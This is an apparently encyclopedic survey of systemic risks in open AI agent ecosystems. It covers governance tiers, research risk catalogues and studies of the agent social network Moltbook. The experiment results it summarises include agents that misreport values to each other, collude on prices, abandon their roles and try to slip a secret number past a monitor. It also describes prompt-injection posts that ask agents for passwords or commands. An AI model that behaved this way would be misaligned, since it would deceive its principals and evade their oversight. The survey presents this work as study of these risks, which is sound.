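# Systemic risks of large AI agent ecosystems without governance

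## AI agents, shared platforms and what it means for no one to govern them

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool, observing the result and planning again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. Agents working for many different principals now meet on the same platforms, where they read each other's posts, install each other's tools and trade with each other. Together they form an agent ecosystem. Its systemic risks are failures that could start in one agent, or in one service that many agents use, and spread through the connections between agents until they harm a large part of the ecosystem. Principals set rules for their own agents, but on much of the open internet nobody can set or enforce rules for how different principals' agents interact.

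### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next rather than following a sequence written beforehand. To move a meeting for a user, for example, an agent might open the calendar, find a clash on Thursday, email the other participant to propose Friday, read the reply and change the entry.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text, and it can pause for human approval. The scaffold is whatever the model can reach from inside that loop, such as files, a web browser, a memory store or a company's internal services.

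The damage an agent can do depends heavily on its tools, which are the functions the model can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools into perception tools, which fetch data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user, but it cannot send an email or move money. If the same model has a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, a mistake may be impossible to undo. Agents also install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability, such as filing expenses with a particular service.

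The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the surrounding software has to store what matters. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, does this with ordinary text files. According to its documentation, each new session begins by loading a file of long-term facts and decisions. Another file describes the agent's personality and limits. ClawDocs' *Core concepts*, an unofficial guide, warns that the model usually, but not always, follows the rules in this file, such as a ban on purchases without approval. The enforced limits are in the approval settings and the tool policy. The agent can also write to its own files, so a sentence it picked up from a web page may still be in its memory days later, during an unrelated task.

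Memory matters more once agents are connected, and they are easy to connect. For Reid and colleagues, a connection is any channel through which one agent can affect what another does or knows, such as a direct message, a structured request between programs, or a file that both can edit. Assistants working for different employees of one firm already interact through shared documents and calendars. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the channel is a public post. In each case, one agent's output enters another agent's loop as text, and the receiving model cannot reliably distinguish information from commands. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

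### What "without governance" means

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents when they interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system. For example, an insurer whose agents pass claims to one another can rewrite their instructions, read all their logs and shut down the whole system. Interactions between the agents can still cause failures, but the insurer has the authority to intervene.

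In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The typical case is an online marketplace where buyers' agents negotiate with sellers' agents. No participant can inspect or stop the others' agents, but the marketplace can decide who takes part, keep shared records and require a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. If a buyer's agent commits to spending more than its principal intended, there is at least a dispute process.

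In open environments, no authority covers everyone, though individual agents may still be controlled by whoever deploys them. A company that sends an agent onto the open web may log its every action, cap its spending and require human sign-off on large purchases. Those controls do not bind the agent at the other end, whose principal and motives may be unknown, and the company may not even be able to tell whether it is dealing with an AI. No one has authority over the interaction itself. Reid and colleagues list some of the powers that nobody holds in this tier: to require every agent to carry an identity, to shut down agents across many deployments, or to insist that agents communicate in a form that humans can read.

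Voluntary arrangements can fill part of the gap. Agents whose operators adopt the same standards can check shared identity registries and reputation systems before dealing with each other. This approach is called polycentric governance because several independent authorities operate side by side. Reid and colleagues judge these systems largely immature in 2026. Because participation is voluntary, the systems also don't cover anyone who declines to join.

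An organisation can change tier without noticing. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers can reasonably think it governs the whole system. If a customer then sends their own agent to argue about a refund, the firm's agent is dealing with one the firm does not control. The line between the federated and open tiers is also blurry. A platform with an owner and terms of service can still be close to open if anyone can register any number of agents under any name and the owner cannot tell who runs them, because the owner can then barely enforce the terms.

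Most corporate agents had not yet reached the open tier in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mainly used agents for internal work that staff could check, or for narrow customer-facing jobs with strict limits. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across different business functions through explicit protocols. Consumers move faster because they can install a personal agent at home without a risk department's approval.

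### Systemic risk

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, trace the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, an event with very large consequences even when it is improbable. The textbook example is a bank run. Each depositor who withdraws savings from a shaky bank is acting sensibly, but when all of them do so at once, the bank fails and can bring down others that were counting on its money. Stein extends this concern to AI agents, warning that if many financial agents used banking tools to make automated withdrawals at once, they could set off a liquidity crisis.

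A serious accident is not necessarily systemic. Commercial AI agents have deleted live databases, which is a disaster for the owner and its customers, but the damage may stop there. Failures among a thousand unconnected agents need not be systemic either, if each agent fails occasionally and for unrelated reasons. Systemic risk requires either a path by which one failure triggers the next or a common cause that makes many agents fail together. Darius and colleagues also include harm that builds slowly, citing the role of social media ranking algorithms in political polarisation.

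They also stress that a system can behave badly even when each agent in it behaves well. Reid and colleagues give an example with only two agents. A contractor asks the company's assistant to book a flight to Sydney next week for a conference, with two nights at a hotel near the venue. The assistant passes an accurate summary to a second agent that makes bookings, but the summary does not mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes what is usually right, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

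A tester who examined either agent alone might well have passed it. The assistant relayed the request faithfully, and the booking agent used defaults that suit most of its requests. The fault appears only when the assistant leaves out the departure airport and the booking agent assumes one, so the remedy belongs in the handoff between them. If the assistant has to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, a blank field makes the booking agent stop and ask.

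One wrong ticket is not a systemic event, and the company in the example owned both agents, so it could test them together and impose the form. In an open environment, nobody can impose the form or borrow a stranger's agent for a joint test. There are also too many combinations to test. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, not counting larger groups, and the agents change as their memories and skills change.

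In March 2026, Stein described the structural risks of AI agents, those that come from deploying them on a large scale, as mostly theoretical.

### What exists in 2026

OpenClaw is the best-known framework for personal agents. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 as a weekend project and renamed it several times before settling on its present name. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, it drew 25,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in a single day, and by mid-February 2026 Steinberger had joined OpenAI while the project moved to an open-source foundation. The software runs on the user's own machine and receives instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can also act without waiting for instructions. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes an agent that stays on in the background,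 checks in at regular intervals, reads files, browses the web and sends email while its owner sleeps. New abilities come from ClawHub, a public directory of skills.

The project's GitHub page has shown about 359,000 stars, and The AI Corner, a newsletter, quotes Steinberger as saying that more than 18,000 people had reported problems or proposed code changes within eight months. These figures measure attention and effort, not the number of running agents. Public excitement has faded. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, puts its peak in March and reports that version 2.0, released at the end of August, shifts its focus to teams, with shared sessions, role-based permissions and stronger isolation. Franzen adds that the improved security is not necessarily on by default.

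OpenClaw's design has spread beyond the project. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026 and acknowledged that OpenClaw had inspired it. More than 500,000 people used Muse in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder. Meta can change or withdraw its service, but OpenClaw's foundation cannot control every copy of its software because the licence lets anyone run and alter one.

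Public registries of tools are a second piece of shared infrastructure, meaning services that many agents depend on at once. Most of the evidence about them concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A developer wraps a service such as a calendar or a crypto wallet in a small program, called an MCP server, so that any compatible agent can use it. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published on MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. According to the institute's accompanying post, *How are AI Agents used?*, there had been around 5,000 a year earlier, and downloads rose over the same year from 80,000 to 14 million.

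Two-thirds of the tools and 90% of downloads served software development and other IT work. Stein found that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of total use over the 16 months. Stein measured use by downloads, but could match them to only 3,854 servers, and a download does not prove that an agent called the tool.

The same study found signs that AI had helped to write the tools in 28% of all servers. Among newly created servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. (The institute's post gives slightly different figures of 29% overall and 55% of new servers in January 2026.) These figures measure assistance, and in many cases a human presumably had the idea and an AI coding agent wrote the code. Even so, the supply of tools no longer depends on how fast people can write them, and Stein warns that tool-making may outgrow human oversight. Mitchell (2026), in *Island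 flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reported a later and larger count in August, for which researchers at the security company Island examined 475,865 tools. Island counted builds of servers, so its total is not directly comparable with Stein's.

Payment systems for agents are newer. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets cardholders at two large banks authorise an agent to complete purchases. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced comparable systems over the same period. These channels are fairly well governed, because known companies run them and can identify the agents using them. Agents can also pay through cryptocurrency tools, where a payment may be impossible to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute counted 46 MCP servers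 able to execute payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, with a notable concentration in cryptocurrency. These figures count the tools available, and the sums agents move through them could be large or trivial.

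## How researchers classify the risks

Researchers began to catalogue the risks of interacting agents before there were large agent platforms to study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), published before the release of OpenClaw, described groups of advanced agents as still rare and mostly confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Four more catalogues followed by August 2026. They cover much of the same ground, but one sorts the risks by group size, one works through scenarios in particular sectors, one focuses on who has authority over the agents, and one tests its entries by experiment.

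### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate, which gives three failure modes. They also identify seven risk factors, or conditions that can lead to these failures.

| Entry | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Failure mode | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate |
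| Conflict | Failure mode | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate, although people want them to |
| Collusion | Failure mode | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market |
| Information asymmetries | Risk factor | Some agents know things that others do not |
| Network effects | Risk factor | A small change in some agents or their connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group |
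| Selection pressures | Risk factor | Training, or people's choices about which agents to use, favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Risk factor | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour |
| Commitment and trust | Risk factor | Agents cannot make credible promises, so they miss deals that would benefit both sides |
| Emergent agency | Risk factor | A group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack |
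| Multi-agent security | Risk factor | Connections between agents open new routes for attack |

The failure in the Sydney flight example came from an information asymmetry, as the booking agent lacked the information that the traveller was a contractor. The result was miscoordination, because both agents were working towards the same booking. The same factor can also produce conflict. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each conceal the price they would settle for, they may fail to reach a deal that both principals would have accepted.

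Hammond and colleagues caution that their seven factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They acknowledge that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever the agents' goals.

### Sorting by size, sector and authority

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, build on that catalogue but arrange the risks by the number of agents involved. Their central idea is the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon, a boundary beyond which a group becomes unstable even though each model in it still behaves as its developers intended. They propose that three things influence where the boundary lies: how the agents are connected, how far outsiders can interpret their reasoning and messages, and how far their goals have drifted apart. Dense connections let errors spread quickly, while sparse ones make them harder for the group to correct.

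One classification lists 16 risks by the number of agents involved. Seven arise among two to five agents, such as semantic drift, in which the meaning of a term shifts as agents paraphrase one another. Four arise among dozens or hundreds of agents, including false consensus. The other five, such as collusion and polarisation, affect the whole system.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest ways to measure how close a group of agents is to the horizon, such as the time an error takes to reach half the group. But they do not give a value at which a group crosses it, so nobody can yet use the horizon to tell a stable group from an unstable one. They present the work as conceptual, with experiments to follow. Some of the risks they list also fail the paper's own definition, under which a risk is emergent only if tests of a single model cannot reveal it. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency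 to agree with whoever it is talking to, which a researcher can observe in one chatbot.

Darius and colleagues argue that systemic risks depend on the sector. A financial collapse, for example, spreads through a pattern of connections that probably exists in no other sector. They therefore built two detailed scenarios. In the first, agents trade electricity on a smart grid, and the dangers include herding, tacit collusion, chaotic prices and communication methods that the agents develop themselves. The second is about social welfare, where the danger is implicit social scoring. The researchers consider Hammond and colleagues' work the closest to their own, but focus more on consequences for society at large. The two scenarios can show how harm could plausibly arise, but not that it has happened.

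In Reid and colleagues' classification, a risk factor triggers a mechanism, the mechanism produces a failure mode, and the failure has a consequence unless someone contains it. For example, several agents running on the same model (the factor) may make the same mistake and confirm one another's answer (the failure). Their principal may then act on that answer and lose money (the consequence). This layout shows where safeguards can act, either to prevent the failure or to limit the damage once it has begun.

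For open environments, Reid and colleagues add six risk factors to those already present under stronger governance:

- Agents can change the infrastructure they use.
- Agents persist and accumulate resources.
- Nobody can establish a stranger's motives or abilities in advance.
- Informal habits become hard to change once enough agents follow them.
- Attackers can target the systems that verify agents.
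- No authority can set rules for everyone.

They then describe six failures in how agents interact. These are miscoordination, infection through shared infrastructure, collusion through shared infrastructure, collective agency, Sybil attacks (in which one party poses as many) and the capture of shared infrastructure by a few agents. Five more concern governance itself:

- Nobody can issue identities to all agents.
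- Agents copy themselves without permission.
- Agents communicate in forms that humans cannot read.
- Tests cannot rule out hidden abilities.
- Tests go out of date as the environment changes.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents shaping or capturing their infrastructure at scale. They also assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, so they do not analyse interactions between two people's personal agents, which OpenClaw makes easy.

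The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also covers the subject. According to Reid and colleagues, its second edition greatly expanded the coverage of agents. Two of its findings, they write, are that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails and that interactions between agents introduce further risks. Neither finding shows which interactions are the most dangerous.

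### A catalogue tested by experiment

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defined 15 risks and tried to make them occur. Twelve of the risks fall into three categories, and the other three fit none of them. The first category covers agents that exploit incentives at others' expense. The second covers poor group judgement, when agents defer to a majority or an authority instead of weighing the evidence. The third covers failures to adapt, when agents stick to their roles or instructions even though they should ask a question or change the plan.

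For each risk, the researchers built a small simulated task with fixed rules, decided in advance what would count as failure, and ran the task several times.

| Category | Risk | Staged setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Tacit collusion | Three sellers price identical goods over ten rounds | High or rising prices in 4 of 15 runs |
| Incentives | Monopolised access | Three agents queue for cheap computing time and can move one another forward | The first agent moved an ally forward in 4 of 6 runs |
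| Incentives | Task avoidance | Three agents choose among required steps with unequal rewards | The project failed in 9 of 18 runs |
| Incentives | Misreporting | One drone passes map values to another | False values in all 8 runs, affecting 56% of values on average |
| Incentives | Exploiting private information | A seller's agent learns about the buyer's position | The seller took up to 68% of the available gain when it knew the buyer's limit |
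| Group judgement | Majority sway | Agents assess a false news story | Wrong verdict in 6 of 10 runs |
| Group judgement | Majority sway | Agents debate how to repair a phone | Wrong repair in 6 of 8 runs with a mistaken majority |
| Group judgement | Deference to authority | Five agents plan a medical treatment, one of them a senior doctor with a wrong plan | Wrong plan in 10 of 10 runs when prompts stressed the doctor's experience, 0 of 10 otherwise |
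| Adaptation | Deadlock | Three agents with conflicting cultural norms plan a festival | No agreement in 2 of 3 runs without mediation, 0 of 3 with it |
| Adaptation | Rigid obedience | Market news contradicts a user's trading instructions | The agents never sold in 4 of 12 runs and sold late in 7 |
| Adaptation | Failure to ask | Travel and trading agents receive ambiguous requests | No clarifying question in any run, although the model asked when working alone |
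| Adaptation | Duplicated work | One agent divides a report among three others | Some overlap in all 18 runs |
| Adaptation | Abandoned roles | A packing agent loses points while it waits for a slower picking agent | The packer switched roles in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 of 10 with GPT-4o mini |
| Other | Resource overreach | Five agents share one server | Excess demand under all three sets of prompts |
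| Other | Hidden messages | One agent tries to get a secret number past a monitor | No success in 10 runs |
| Other | Semantic drift | Three agents in turn convert a product report into an advertisement | Average distortion of 5.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The most convincing results come from experiments that changed only one thing. In the medical test, the doctor recommended the same wrong treatment every time, and only the prompts for the last two agents varied. When those prompts stressed the doctor's experience, both agents always followed the doctor, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong. In the festival test, changing the prompt of the agent that summarised each round, so that it also proposed compromises, was enough to change the outcome.

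Huang and colleagues are less convincing when they explain why a failure occurred. In the news experiment, seven agents gathered reports from popular outlets, three checked specialist sources, and a summarising agent gave the verdict. The researchers suggest that this agent conformed to a mistaken majority. But in four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, by their own count, more agents called the story false than true, so the summarising agent had overruled them. It may have given too much weight to the popularity or authority of the story's sources, which would be a different failure. Conformity explains the phone experiment better. The wrong repair won in six of the eight runs where most debating agents had a role that favoured it, and in only one of the eight where most had the opposing role.

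Another problem is the small number of runs. The sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic prompts, in none of five when the prompts also encouraged long-term thinking, and in three of five when the researchers added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Huang and colleagues suspect that personality affects how often agents collude. But even if it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between none and three would occur by chance about one time in six.

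The staged settings also differ from an open ecosystem. The largest groups had 11 agents, whereas an open ecosystem could have thousands, and the researchers wrote all the prompts. Several tasks built in an incentive to misbehave, such as the penalty for a packer that waited. Most resembled a process that a single company would own and could redesign, and none involved independent principals with real money at stake. The models the paper names for particular experiments, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old by late 2026 standards. Newer models may ask more questions when a request is unclear, but they may also be better at exploiting an incentive. The experiments show that these failures can happen, and sometimes which design choice triggers them, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

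### Where the catalogues disagree

Researchers use confusingly different terms for the same problem. For example, five agents sharing a server each request enough computing power for their own task, the total exceeds the server's capacity, and everyone's work suffers. Huang and colleagues call this competitive resource overreach, while Reid and colleagues call it a failure to manage a shared resource. Bisconti and colleagues would call it miscoordination, which they define as individually sensible choices that harm the group. Hammond and colleagues use miscoordination only for agents with a shared goal, so under their scheme, agents that put their own tasks first are in conflict.

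Papers also define "tacit collusion" differently. Reid and colleagues reserve the term for agents that converge by watching one another's actions, and call open communication about strategy explicit collusion. Huang and colleagues let their sellers broadcast messages to one another, so any run in which the sellers used those messages to discuss prices would be explicit collusion under Reid and colleagues' stricter definition.

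Some risks appear as causes in one catalogue and outcomes in another. Hammond and colleagues treat emergent agency as a risk factor, while Reid and colleagues treat it as a failure mode. Both choices are defensible, because a group that pursues a goal no principal chose has already gone wrong and may cause further failures. Attacks are harder to classify. An agent that passes a malicious instruction to its neighbours fits none of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion), so they can include the attack only under a risk factor, multi-agent security. Reid and colleagues list nearly the same fact twice, since they count the lack of an authority that could require identities as a risk factor and the lack of anyone able to issue them as a failure mode.

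Reid and colleagues' definitions help separate risk factors from failures. The researchers point out that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy its agents successfully. For example, sharing a model is a risk factor because thousands of agents can do so for years without incident. A failure occurs if a fault in that model stops them all at once.

None of the catalogues estimates how likely the failures it lists are in real ecosystems. Hammond and colleagues call for new methods to assess how likely and severe the risks are. Darius and colleagues set out to identify risks, and Reid and colleagues leave the assessment to each organisation because it depends on what the agents do.

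Huang and colleagues' failure rates cannot fill this gap, because each applies only to its staged setting. If one medical system in a hundred told its agents to respect a particular expert, and that expert was wrong in one case out of twenty, always deferring would cause an error in only one case out of 2,000 across all the systems. Huang and colleagues measured only how often the agents deferred, so the other two numbers would have to come from real deployments.

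### Four grades of evidence

Since nobody has reliable probabilities, each failure mode below carries a grade for the kind of evidence behind it:

- Observed among AI agents in use: the failure has happened to agents that were working for real principals outside a test.
- Observed in a comparable older system: the same mechanism has caused failures in, for example, automated trading or registries of ordinary software, and agents share the features that made it possible.
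- Shown only in experiments: researchers have produced the failure with AI agents under conditions they arranged.
- Argued only: the case rests on reasoning, scenarios or abstract models.

A failure mode that fits several grades receives the one highest on the list. An attack that researchers stage as a test counts as an experiment, even if they use publicly available tools. An incident counts as observed even if it harmed only one user, so the grade alone does not show that a failure has spread through an ecosystem. The grade also does not measure severity, since a failure supported only by argument could do more damage than one that happens every week.

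## Moltbook: what a platform of more than a million registered agents showed

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit where AI agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, while humans can only read. Because the posts are public, researchers could observe thousands of agents with different principals interacting outside a laboratory. Within two months, they had published more than a dozen studies, which disagree about how much of the content was harmful and how much of it originated with people.

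### From launch to sale

Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, launched Moltbook on 27 January 2026. He says an AI assistant wrote all of Moltbook's code, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

Agents joined by installing a skill. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill included instructions for an OpenClaw agent to add Moltbook to its regular check-ins. At each check-in, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The checklist specified a visit every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Owners had to confirm an account by email and with a post on X, but any program could register an agent with a single request.

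The site was nearly empty for three days before posting surged. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted 429 posts at the start of the surge on 30 January and 44,411 by the end of the next day. Some posts were strange enough to make the news. Agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, quotes Elon Musk calling the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which some people expect AI progress to escape human control.

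Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access keys for agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Neowin reported that some of those messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts. An outsider with an agent's key could post as that agent. After Moltbook's first attempted fix, Wiz could still edit agents' posts. Moltbook went offline on 1 February for about 44 hours and reset every key.

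Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). DW reported that the companies did not disclose the price. Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI laboratory. According to The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah valued Moltbook as a registry that ties verified agents to human owners. Existing users could keep using the site "temporarily".

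Moltbook was still running in early October. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised that month, reports about 10,000 new posts a day. Weekly active agents had peaked near 124,000 during the launch and had since fallen by more than 90%. Only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day.

### How many agents and how many people

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents when Wiz examined it, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the total above two million. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how fast an owner could register agents, and Wiz told Infosecurity Magazine that a simple loop could have created millions.

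Most of the registered agents never did anything, so the 17,000 owners were not each running 88 active bots. De Marzo and colleagues found that about 185,000 agents, or 12% of 1.5 million, posted or commented over eight months. Jiang and colleagues found that by the end of January, shortly before Wiz published its findings, 12,684 agents had created a post or a community, which is fewer than the number of owners.

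Some of the active accounts were not independent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) checked 27,269 agents for names numbered in sequence, matching hours of activity and duplicate text, and found such signs of a shared operator in 13.7% of them. The largest operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

### Who was behind the posts

An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent at irregular times will make its posting irregular too. Li used this difference to estimate how many agents acted on their own. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced.

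The results changed greatly between two versions of the study that Li released five days apart.

| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Minimum posts per author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to the longer period and to a decision to ignore the timing of comments. But the larger dataset also weakened the evidence for the method. In Li's first version, agents that posted irregularly were more likely to have owners with throwaway X accounts and to write promotional text, but both associations disappeared in the second version.

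That left the outage as the main check. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the reset, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under close human direction returned first, but elsewhere in the same version describes scheduled agents as resuming before people re-engaged.

The outage could also distort the scores. An agent that posts every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.2 and be labelled "human-influenced" if the gap counts as an interval. An agent that posts at a random half of its check-ins scores about 0.7, which is "unclear". A simple script with no AI can look perfectly autonomous. Li also had no sample of agents whose true status was known, and 82% of authors posted too rarely to classify, so the percentages are rough.

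Li also traced the first appearance of six themes that had made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of them (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range, but such posts became seven times rarer after the outage, which Li takes as a sign that people had been driving them. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's own instructions used the phrase, and the origin of the talk about secret languages is uncertain. The Next Web reports that researchers traced one especially alarming post, about an encrypted channel closed to humans, to a person who had used the security hole to post as an agent.

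Other evidence on how much people directed the agents is mixed. Zhang and colleagues noticed that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners were involved. De Marzo and colleagues reply that the volume of interactions makes it implausible that people directed each one. Both could be right, since an owner can choose a personality and a topic and leave the writing to the model.

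### Why the harm rates differ

Five studies produced percentages that sound alike but measure different things. The two not yet discussed are *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), which looked for toxic posts (harassment), manipulative posts (such as false authority or urgency) and malicious posts (such as scams and attempts to steal passwords), and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which studied posts that might lead other agents to act.

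| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts, 27–31 January | A language model labels each post | 10.4% toxic, 6.7% manipulative, 1.4% malicious; 18.6% in total |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 28 January–13 February | A language model labels each post, and an expert reviews the malicious ones | 3.7% toxic, 12.9% manipulative, 1.5% malicious; 18.3% in total |
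| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments, 27 January–9 March | Software compares each item with labelled examples | 3.1% toxic, 17.3% manipulative, 7.2% malicious; 27.6% in total |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 28 January–5 February | Software searches for keywords and patterns | 28.7% of posts on safety-related topics; attacks in 3–4% of all content |
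| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Software searches for a list of words | 18.4% with "action-inducing" language |

The totals from Jiang and colleagues and from 10a Labs are nearly equal, but their shares of toxic posts differ, which shows that the match is a coincidence. A single incident probably explains much of the difference. 10a Labs reports that one account posted 4,999 copies of a message containing the words "No more humans" within a minute at 16:06 UTC on 31 January. Jiang and colleagues' harm rate peaked in the same hour, at 66.7%. They also found a cluster of 4,535 near-identical posts, probably from the same flood. If their model labelled that whole cluster harmful, excluding it would reduce their total from 18.6% to about 9%. The flood makes up a much smaller share of 10a Labs' dataset, which is five times as large.

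10a Labs warns that its manipulative category may include harmless posts. The malicious share is more reliable, because a security expert reviewed those posts and because Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same share. Even at one or two posts in a hundred, an agent that reads the site all day would see many malicious posts. These included requests for passwords, commands to run on the owner's computer, untrusted skills, and offers of free access to an AI model through a server that could record everything an agent sent. Many appeared in ordinary discussions about how to build or run agents.

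Zerhoudi and colleagues found a malicious share about five times higher than Jiang and colleagues did. They covered comments as well as posts, and a later period in which spam increased, so part of the difference may be real. But their software labels an item by its similarity to examples, so it may mislabel a discussion of cryptocurrency as a scam. It labelled 48% of economic content malicious, compared with 6% in Jiang and colleagues' data. Ten accounts also had a large effect on the total, writing 20.5% of everything the software marked as harmful.

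Zhang and colleagues' figure of 28.7% covers any post that touches on subjects such as consciousness, ethics or security, including warnings about attacks, so it is not a harm rate. Manik and Wang's word list includes "use" and "should", so a post saying that someone should read a poem could count as action-inducing.

Manik and Wang found that warnings made up a larger share of replies to posts with action-inducing language than of replies to other posts. They interpret this as agents enforcing norms without human moderators. But they identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which would also appear in a friendly conversation about computer security. They could not tell whether any agent had followed an instruction or whether a warning had stopped an agent from doing so.

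Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that 7.5% of responses to attacks were defensive and 4.9% compliant, while 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical idea. They also report that attacks received six times the average score of other posts, and conclude that appeals to "awakening" and autonomy work better than technical tricks. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion. Three of the four top-scoring posts came from accounts that Li identifies as part of a coordinated bot operation. One had more than 700,000 votes, although Zhang and colleagues never saw more than about 10,000 agents active in a day. Another post in their data described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it.

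### A crowd with little conversation

Agents on Moltbook posted a great deal but rarely talked to one another. Zhang and colleagues examined 148,273 pairs of agents in which one had replied to the other, and found that the second agent had also replied to the first in only 4.1% of them. They also found that 88.8% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. They call this an "illusion of sociality". Zerhoudi and colleagues, who studied a longer period with more data, found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started.

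De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook as a whole resembles human communities. A few posts attract most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. Voting differs from Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many.

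These findings are compatible because patterns in the totals can arise without conversation. If agents comment on whatever the feed shows them and the feed favours popular posts, a few posts will collect most of the comments even if no agent ever answers a reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human exchange or a new form of social behaviour.

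Zerhoudi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: agents followed Moltbook's checklist, which had no step for checking replies to their own posts until March. The researchers recovered old copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, daily posts about cryptocurrency there fell by 83%, though much of that drop reflected a general decline in posting. The number of posts halved after Moltbook introduced a new checklist in March with an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made it a numbered step.

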